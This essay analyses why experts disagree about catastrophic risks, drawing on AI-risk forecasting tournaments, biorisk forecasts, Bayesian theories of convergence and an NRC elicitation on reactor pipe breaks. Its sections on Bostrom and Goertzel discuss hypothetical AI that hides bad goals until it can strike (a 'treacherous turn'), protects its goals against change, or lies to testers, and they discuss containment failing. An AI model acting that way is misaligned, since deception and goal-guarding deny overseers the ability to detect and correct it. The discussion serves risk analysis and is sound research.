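
The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline, which covered AI causing extinction, AI misalignment halving the population, and human wellbeing falling to a very low level because of AI. The concerned group's median was a 40% chance of at least one of these within a thousand years, and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group put nearly all of its risk before 2100. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that.

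Both groups also thought it very likely (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned group) that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

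It is useful to know that the sceptics have some concerns about AI. But when a question combines extinction, misuse and widespread misery over a thousand years, people have many more ways to reach a similar total, and nobody can check their answers.

The breakdown by cause is more useful here, because it separates accidents from misuse. For extinction by 2100, the medians were:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
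|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans misuse AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The top two rows both describe AI accidents, because an AI that sets out to kill everyone is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. The groups disagreed about accidents by roughly two and a half to three orders of magnitude, and about misuse by just over one. Misuse may have been less contentious because everyone has seen people use technology to kill each other.

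### Two ways to multiply

Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants were more likely to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One of them, "Teshi", pointed out that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

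An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 1 in 4 chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. None of the individual numbers looks extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Which list is right depends on what happens if nobody does anything special, and a forecasting question about 2030 doesn't address that.

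Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as part of a difference in worldview, with the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this only counts as a worldview if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects, and otherwise might be special pleading. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. The study covered only AI, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

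The project's other results also call for caution. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, and found many of those concerned about AI risk through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would not change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because of new attention from policymakers.

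### Track records so far

If debate doesn't settle the matter, perhaps past accuracy can show whom to believe. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

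| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less wrong. The four results are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because language models improved faster than expected and that lifted all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the tests were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had expected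 a faster fall in cost, with a median forecast of $3.50 against the superforecasters' $4.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

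The short-run questions barely test the long-run disagreement. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030 were 0.02% among experts and 0.0001% among superforecasters. If humanity survives past 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.0002.

Fast progress in AI is better evidence, but mainly about how fast AI is advancing. The LEAP experts' median forecast for 2050 varied only fivefold with the speed of progress, far less than the gap between the two groups in the 2023 experiment.

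### When a condition comes true

Conditional forecasts can reveal what people disagree about, and if the condition comes true, researchers can also check whether people changed their minds as they said they would. The institute's July 2025 study of AI and epidemics came close to such a test. It concerns misuse rather than accidents, mainly the risk that a chatbot will help somebody make a biological weapon.

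The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI can match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median is 1.25%. That estimate falls back to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against misuse and the law requires synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

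According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* notes that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test. If the experts' conditional forecasts reflected their real views, their median forecast should have risen about fivefold.

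The institute later put a similar question to a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median of 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, even though AI had passed the virology test months before. This may be because the forecasters were different people, because some didn't know about the test result, or because they expected better safeguards. Still, it is a reason not to assume that forecasters who say they would go to 1.5% will do so once the condition is met.

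This second panel had an experimental result to react to. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

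Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. The change was small given that the forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the steps between a chatbot and an epidemic. When forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose only to 0.7%.

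Parry and colleagues also found that the estimates moved closer together. The middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a 200-fold difference, and the range was much narrower in the second. This is the most encouraging result in any of these experiments, but some of the agreement may be conformity, because forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results.

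### Faster AI, same argument

In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast, so that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts the computing power that goes into a model and improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

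The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

Both groups then estimated the probability of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress was three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

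With 18 participants, one or two people could shift a median, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the pattern fits the 2023 experiment. Participants could name a test result that would narrow their disagreement about what AI will be able to do, but not one that would narrow their disagreement about how much harm will follow. They may also have interpreted the condition differently. Experts generally took a tripling of progress to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on whether it meant that.

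## Theory: why estimates spread and when data bring them together

Two experts whose estimates of a catastrophe differ by a factor of several hundred may disagree only moderately about each step towards it. Suppose an accident happens only if six things go wrong in turn. One expert gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each a 30% chance. They differ by a factor of three at each step, so their estimates of the accident, about 53% (0.9⁶) and 0.07% (0.3⁶), differ by a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

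The two estimates differ by a factor of 729 only because the same expert gives the higher figure at every step. If a coin toss decided who gave the higher figure each time, the differences would cancel exactly in 31% of cases, the most common result would be a ninefold gap, and the full factor of 729 would occur one time in 32. So when two real experts differ by almost three orders of magnitude, something has probably pushed all of one person's answers in the same direction. It could be a general outlook, such as whether they see AI as a tool or an agent, which divided the experts in Field's survey.

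Data can help more when all six opinions come from one outlook, because evidence against that outlook at one step may change the other five answers too. If the opinions are unrelated, a record that settles one step only reduces the ratio from 729 to 243.

### Bostrom and Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, broke down a real dispute in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in a wide range of fields, in a 2014 book. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel then disputed some of his core arguments. Baum and colleagues compared the two using ASI-PATH, a fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce an accident. In ASI-PATH, a global catastrophe requires all of the following:

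1. An AI that can improve itself into a superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody creates one, and it improves itself.
3. People fail to contain it.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It fails to give itself safe goals.
6. Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it from acting on them.

The probability of a catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about containment and goals, so Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1.

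On containment, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel thought such an AI would misbehave openly before it learned to lie convincingly, because lies are hard to maintain. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". On safe goals, Bostrom thought it much easier to build an AI that calculates digits of pi than one that shares human values, whereas Goertzel thought AI could learn values as it learns other complicated things. Bostrom also expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel thought superintelligent minds might converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice, although he accepted that these might permit things people would find abhorrent.

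| | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

None of the individual ratios is large, but together they turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into a 51% chance. If the two also differed in the same direction by a factor of three on each of the three remaining conditions, the overall ratio would be about 140.

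These numbers do little more than illustrate the method. Baum and colleagues chose them by reading the two men's arguments, and say that many could be wrong, even by several orders of magnitude. They also think the true probability of condition 2 is well below 1, which would lower both totals. Their own weighting of the arguments gave about 25%. They sided mostly with Goertzel on containment, partly because of a judgement specific to 2017, that AI could recognise faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with lies.

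The steps can also affect each other. Isolating an AI from the outside world should make containment more likely to succeed, but might also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about the steps, so Bostrom favoured strict isolation and Goertzel favoured an open project.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Multiplying many small probabilities can produce an extremely low estimate, which is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall probability has to add the other case:

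**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at about one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives a one in a million probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

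The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

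Their main case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. For an American collider called RHIC, physicists had calculated that the risk from one mechanism, a runaway conversion of the planet into "strange matter", was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, which reviewers missed and nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom then corrected it and got an even lower figure, below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion was still reassuring despite the flaw in the original argument.

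Some spoken estimates are much lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The written analysis gave no probability, which seems wiser.

An error in an estimate of 30% could as easily have made it too high as too low, but an error in an estimate of one in a billion has probably made it too low, because almost any alternative is higher. Likewise, an error in an estimate of 99.9999% has probably made it too high. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also accept some tiny probabilities, such as the odds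 of winning a lottery, which people calculate correctly because they know how the draw works and see the results.

Ord and colleagues say the hardest part to estimate is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This probability is a new source of spread. Suppose two people agree on the physics and accept every line of the one-in-a-billion report. One thinks it has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe. The other puts both figures at 1 in 10,000. The first person's overall estimate is about 1 in 10,000 and the second's is about 1 in 90 million, nearly four orders of magnitude lower.

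A conclusion is more reliable when independent arguments support it. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a method on events that can be counted. If the method that gives a probability of one in a billion for the worst disaster also predicts how often smaller ones happen, analysts can compare that prediction with the record.

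### Two experts and 2,000 years of records

In the chemical plant example, Expert A put the chance of a deadly explosion at 1 in 100 a year and Expert B put it at 1 in 100,000. If both now receive 20 years of records from 100 similar plants (2,000 plant-years), how much closer should their estimates be?

Whether data bring experts together depends on their whole priors, not only on the estimates they state. The usual simple model is a Poisson process, in which accidents happen independently at a constant average rate. Nobody knows the rate, so each expert's prior is a probability curve over its possible values. A gamma distribution is a convenient choice of curve, and its two parameters work like an imaginary accident record. The shape is the number of accidents in that record, and the pseudo-exposure is the number of years it covers. The mean of the curve is the shape divided by the pseudo-exposure.

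Let A's prior have shape 0.5 and 50 years of pseudo-exposure, for a mean of 0.01 a year. B's has shape 0.5 and 50,000 years, for a mean of 0.00001. To update, each expert adds the real record to the imaginary one:

**new mean = (shape + accidents observed) ÷ (pseudo-exposure + years observed)**

| Explosions in 2,000 years | A's new mean, per year | B's new mean, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
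| 0 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 104,000 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 in 820 | 1 in 20,800 | 25 |
| 8 | 1 in 241 | 1 in 6,118 | 25 |

Exposure alone cuts the ratio from 1,000 to about 25, or from 3 orders of magnitude to 1.4, however many accidents the plants have. Both priors have the same shape, so the numerator is the same for both experts and cancels, leaving 52,000 ÷ 2,050.

Whose estimate changes more depends on the number of explosions. If there are none, A's estimate falls by a factor of 41 and B's by only 4%. If there are eight, A's falls by a factor of 2.4 and B's rises 16-fold.

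After that, the estimates converge slowly. The ratio falls to 10 after 5,500 years of real exposure and to 2 after 49,900. This is because B's estimate still includes 50,000 imaginary years, and the real record outweighs them only once it is about as long.

After eight explosions, B's estimate looks unreasonable, because it is still 1 in 6,118 a year when the observed rate is 1 in 250. B's prior gave a record of exactly eight explosions a probability of about one in a trillion, while A's gave it 2.5%. An observer who had trusted A and B equally beforehand should now favour A's prior by about 27 billion to one. But B started with only one prior and can only update that one, so B can't switch to A's.

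### Leaving room for a surprise

Suppose that Expert C thinks B's figure of 1 in 100,000 a year is 99% likely to be right, but gives a 1% chance to a rate of 1 in 250. C's mean is about 1 in 20,000, only five times B's. Anyone who asked each expert for a single number would conclude that the two roughly agree.

Eight explosions in 2,000 years separate them completely. At the higher rate, the expected number is 8. At the lower rate it is 0.02. The record is therefore more likely at the higher rate by a factor of

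**(8 ÷ 0.02)⁸ × e^−(8 − 0.02) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷**

C's initial odds were 99 to 1 against the higher rate. They are now about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour, and C's estimate is 1 in 250. C would have come to favour the higher rate long before the eighth explosion. One explosion in the first 250 years would have raised C's probability for the higher rate from 1% to about 60%, and a second by year 500 would have raised it to more than 99%.

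The difference comes from how much probability each expert gave to being badly wrong. C gave 1% to a rate of 1 in 250, while B's curve gives a total probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁸ to all rates that high or higher. B probably didn't mean to be so sure. Someone who says "about 1 in 100,000" and then picks a convenient curve may not realize how little probability it puts in the tail. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any factual claim a probability of zero, even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. B's curve technically follows this advice, but 10⁻⁸⁸ is zero for any practical purpose.

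An expert is sometimes right to update slowly. If B's 50,000 years reflect real knowledge, such as decades of tests on the same valves, then 2,000 more years should change B's estimate little. Slow updating is a problem when experts adopt that much pseudo-exposure because the design looks sound on paper.

C's prior is also flawed, because it allows only two rates. The example makes it look better than it is, since the higher rate happens to match eight explosions in 2,000 years exactly. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, C would grow more and more certain of 1 in 100,000 as the record grew, because that rate fits the record less badly than the higher one, and would be wrong by a factor of 50. A better prior spreads some probability over every rate between the extremes.

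An elicitation can reveal both problems in advance. Besides a best guess, the organisers can ask each expert how likely it is that the true rate is 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher, and how they would revise their estimate after one accident, or five.

### What a clean record can show

The worst kinds of accident usually have no recorded cases. If the rate is r per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing no accidents in N units is e^−rN, which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. This is the basis for the rule of three: if there are no accidents in N units, the rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/N or more, the chance of seeing no accidents would be at most 5%.

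The exposure needed grows in proportion to how rare the accident is. A unit could be a year at a plant or a single task that somebody gives an AI agent:

| Rate to rule out, per unit | Units needed with no accident | Time for 1,000 plants | Time at a million agent runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years | Under 5 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 years | 3 days |
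| 1 in a hundred million | 300 million | 300,000 years | 300 days |

A single accident raises the requirement by more than half, because the 95% limit then becomes about 4.7/N.

The last column is good news for AI only if the accident could have happened in the runs being counted. Popular software builds up exposure much faster than chemical plants do, but a hundred million runs in which an agent summarises emails provide almost no evidence about what it would do in the control room of a power grid. The runs are also less independent than separate plants, because copies of one model share the same faults. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions may stay hidden in every copy until those conditions arise. When the developer replaces the model, some of the old record stops applying.

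The rule gives only an upper limit on the probability of an explosion. After 2,000 plant-years without one, that limit is 1 in 667 a year. A's new estimate of 1 in 4,100 and B's of 1 in 104,000 are both well below it, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

A count of years without explosions can put an upper limit on the risk of an explosion, but this method fails altogether for extinction. As Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in correcting the collider argument, people can only look back on a history in which their planet survived. Observers in a dangerous universe who had been lucky so far would therefore have the same clean record as observers in a safe one.

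### When opinions merge

A and B would eventually agree, even if it took hundreds of thousands of years. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. It covers two people who have different priors about a process and watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of everything still to come will become arbitrarily close, and each can be sure of this in advance. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

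QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows what happens when the condition fails. One person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 75%. Neither will ever change their forecast, because each can attribute any run of heads or tails to luck.

The lecture also simulates two people who do meet the condition. One first expects heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. But when QuantEcon repeated the exercise with 80 coins and 2,000 flips each, the five pairs that converged most slowly all had coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. The person expecting mostly heads had given such coins almost no probability beforehand.

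Accident rates are this kind of quantity, but the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. It requires probabilities to be above zero, however small, so B's 1 in 10⁸⁸ qualifies. It also assumes that everybody sees the same data. It guarantees agreement only about future observations, so people may still disagree about what causes them.

### Agreeing on the numbers but not on what they mean

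Models of learning commonly assume that people know how to interpret the evidence. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) dropped this assumption. They proved that even a vanishingly small doubt about how to interpret the evidence can leave two rational people with very different beliefs after infinitely many shared observations.

This is a version of their simplest example, with invented numbers. An optimist and a pessimist study whether the safeguards on an AI system are sound. The optimist's prior is two in three that they are, and the pessimist's is one in three. Each time the system malfunctions, both see whether a safeguard stopped the malfunction. The optimist expects safeguards to stop very close to 90% of malfunctions if they are sound and 10% if they are not. The pessimist expects 85% and 15%. Each also allows a one-in-a-million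 chance that the percentage is meaningless, perhaps because the logs record only the easy cases.

Suppose the long-run figure is 90%. The optimist predicted this figure and becomes almost certain that the safeguards are sound. The pessimist expected 85% or 15%, and with enough data chance cannot explain the difference, so the pessimist concludes that the logs are meaningless and returns to a probability of one in three. If the figure is 85%, the pessimist becomes almost certain that the safeguards are sound and the optimist returns to two in three. If it is 10% or 15%, whoever predicted it becomes almost certain that the safeguards are unsound, and the other returns to their prior. At any other figure, both return to their priors. Their probabilities always end up at least about a third apart.

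If the safeguards have stopped 90% of malfunctions so far, both experts put the probability that they will stop the next one at 90%, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. They still disagree about whether the safeguards are sound, and more log entries will not settle that. Before seeing any data, each expert was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

The example is contrived, since few people would throw out a dataset because it showed 90% instead of 85%. How widely the problem applies depends on how people treat surprises. In a smoother version of the example, Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement survives if people's uncertainty about the signals has thin tails, as in a normal bell curve, but breaks down if it has thick tails, meaning that large surprises are unlikely but not extremely so. But thick tails also made Expert C quick to learn,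 and an expert who is ready to believe in a surprising accident rate may be equally ready to believe that the data are unreliable.

After 20 malfunctions, of which safeguards stopped 18, neither the optimist nor the pessimist can tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one, so both conclude that the safeguards are probably sound. Their beliefs separate only after thousands of malfunctions, so an early survey could find agreement that does not last.

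Acemoglu and colleagues give a more natural example about nuclear inspectors. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they suspect their instruments. Similarly, if an AI developer reported a million malfunctions in a week, people might suspect its monitoring tools.

### One near miss, two lessons

Near misses are especially easy to read in two ways. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Scott Plous gave the same article to people who thought nuclear deterrence made the United States safer and people who thought the opposite. The article described a real incident in which a false alarm put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes, until officials realised the mistake. Afterwards, each group was more convinced of its original view.

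Plous concluded that people were bending the evidence to fit their beliefs. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) shows that unbiased people could react the same way. The article described an alarm that failed and a check that worked, and its lesson depends on which of these matters more for safety. Most participants already knew about the incident, so those who still felt safe presumably trusted checks, and reading more about a check that worked reassured them further. Those who worried about faulty alarms had more reason to worry after reading about one.

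This can happen even to people who start with the same estimate, as the precursor identity from the first section shows. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100 a year, because they expect one fault every ten years and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguard fails to stop it. In the first year, a fault occurs and the safeguard stops it.

Suppose two engineers agree that a fault occurs once in ten years on average and that the safeguard fails one time in ten, so both put the probability of an accident at 1 in 100 a year. Over the next year there is one near miss, a fault that the safeguard catches. The first engineer is sure about the fault rate but has little experience of the safeguard, and her prior is equivalent to having seen it fail once in ten attempts. The near miss makes that once in eleven, so her estimate falls to 1 in 110. Her colleague is sure about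 the safeguard but not about the fault rate, and his prior is equivalent to having seen half a fault in five years. He now has one and a half faults in six years, so his estimate rises to 1 in 40. After the near miss, their estimates differ by a factor of almost three.

With more records, these two could count both the faults and the safeguard's failures, which would bring them back together. In Benoît and Dubra's model, everyone starts with the same prior and then receives different private information. Beliefs likewise converge eventually, but individual pieces of news can keep splitting the population along the way. Benoît and Dubra predict that these splits are especially likely among experts who know the same body of evidence and still disagree, because their opinions already reflect different interpretations of it.

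Some reassuring interpretations of near misses are unreasonable. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses in which only chance prevented a disaster, such as a hurricane that could have struck but didn't. People who thought of these as disasters that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. A near miss is evidence that a safeguard works only if the safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the accident. If an incident report omits what prevented the accident, readers can credit either one.

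Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute about containment has the same difficulty. Suppose testers catch an AI system lying to them. On Goertzel's view, this is the sordid stumble, in which the system gives itself away before it can lie well, and the testers can fix it. Someone who expects a treacherous turn would reply that AI systems have begun to lie, and that the testers know only about the lies they caught. Catching more lies won't settle this, because neither side knows how many the testers missed. If developers trained some systems to deceive and gave them to testers without saying which ones, both sides could at least count how many of those systems the testers missed.

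## A panel of engineers on pipe breaks, with and without field data

If the theory is right, experts should roughly agree about accidents they have counted and may disagree by almost any amount about worse ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) comes close to a test of this, because the same engineers estimated the frequency of accidents of six sizes, and only the smallest had ever happened. In these accidents, a pipe or another metal part of the cooling system breaks and water escapes faster than the plant can normally replace it.

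American rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with the sudden, complete break of its largest pipe. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to know whether it could base the rules on a smaller one. The two usual methods, counting past breaks and modeling crack growth on computers, were not good enough to decide this. No medium or large break had ever occurred, and minor changes to the models' inputs could shift the results by several orders of magnitude.

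The clearest results are for pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water in the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Thin metal steam generator tubes carry this hot water through a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine.

### A day of questions for each panellist

The organisers first tried the method on their own staff. They then listed 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panellists came from manufacturers, consultancies, laboratories, a power company and two European safety organisations.

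At the first meeting, in February 2003, the panel practised on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were 65 or older. For each question, panellists and organisers gave a best guess and a range they were 90% sure contained the true answer. The ranges contained the true answer 82% of the time for the population question, but only 61% to 72% of the time for questions about rates of illness. NRC later widened the ranges of the most confident panellists to allow for this.

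The panel also defined base cases, which are well-described situations such as a certain kind of cracking in a certain pipe. Four panellists calculated how often each pipe case would lead to a break. Two worked mainly from records of cracks and leaks, and the other two from computer models. The remaining panellists could use these results as reference points.

The organisers asked the panellists for ratios instead of frequencies because they thought people judge ratios more accurately. In one of their worked examples, a panellist decides that a cooling pipe is 100 times as likely as the base-case pipe to have the smallest kind of break, but only five times as likely to have the second-largest kind. Analysts multiplied the panellists' ratios by the base-case frequencies and added up the results for all the important parts of the plant.

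Each panellist answered alone in a day-long session, so that colleagues could not influence the answers. The interviewers asked for reasons and pointed out where a panellist's numbers contradicted those reasons. Panellists then had one to four months to revise their answers. At a third group meeting, they saw the combined results and the reasons behind unusual answers, and could revise again. Most did not change their estimates, so pressure to conform at this late stage probably explains little of the agreement described below.

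### A factor of 8 and a factor of ten million

These results are for pressurised-water reactors that have run for about 25 years. Each category includes all larger breaks. The last column compares the panellists' highest and lowest medians.

| Category | Leak, litres a minute | Width of hole | Group's median, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 1.3 cm | 1 in 260 | 8 |
| 2 | 5,700 | 4 cm | 1 in 7,100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
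| 3 | 19,000 | 8 cm | 1 in 290,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 95,000 | 18 cm | 1 in 3.2 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 380,000 | 36 cm | 1 in 83 million | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 79 cm | 1 in 830 million | about 10 million |

The panel also assessed boiling-water reactors, which boil water in the core and so have no steam generator tubes. For these reactors, the highest median was 30 times the lowest for the smallest breaks, 600 times for larger breaks, and more than 1,700 times for still larger ones.

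The engineers seem to have disagreed less about large breaks in boiling-water reactors than in pressurised-water ones, perhaps because the pipes in boiling-water reactors had cracked so often. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) lists 648 precursors in the larger pipes of American boiling-water reactors up to 2004, compared with two for pressurised-water reactors.

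The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest depends on only two people's answers, so one outlier could produce most of it. Nine panellists gave estimates for pressurised-water reactors. The ratio would be ten million if eight had agreed exactly and the ninth had answered seven orders of magnitude lower, but also if the nine answers had been evenly spaced over that range.

NRC also reported 95% confidence intervals for the group's estimates, and the widest covered about three orders of magnitude. These intervals don't distinguish a panel with one outlier from a panel with evenly spaced answers either, since the same formula would give widths of about 3.6 and 3.7 orders of magnitude. When the analysts measured disagreement by quartiles instead, which hardly depend on a single outlier, they got narrower but comparable intervals. This suggests that outliers widened the original intervals,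 but that experts in the middle of the panel also disagreed.

The panellists mostly agreed about what causes large breaks. They named the same kinds of corrosion and metal fatigue, and nearly all of them thought welds were the most likely place for a failure. Most also thought that a small pipe is more likely to break completely than a large pipe is to open a hole of the same size. But they gave different estimates of how often a crack in a thick pipe will grow into a break before anyone finds it, which can't be worked out from the causes alone.

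The group's figure for the largest break also excludes earthquakes, damage from falling loads, and deliberate violations of safety rules. A risk of 1 in 830 million is so low that any of these could easily matter more than the breaks the panel considered, just as a mistake in the safety argument for a particle collider could matter more than the calculated risk.

### Eight burst tubes

Much of the agreement about the smallest breaks comes from steam generator tubes. By the end of 2006, American pressurised-water reactors had had eight tube ruptures of this size in 1,986 reactor-years, or 0.0040 per reactor-year. The NRC gives the recorded rate as 0.0032 per calendar year, probably because it multiplied by 0.8 to account for time spent shut down, as the study does elsewhere. The panel's mean was 0.0037, only 16% above the NRC's figure.

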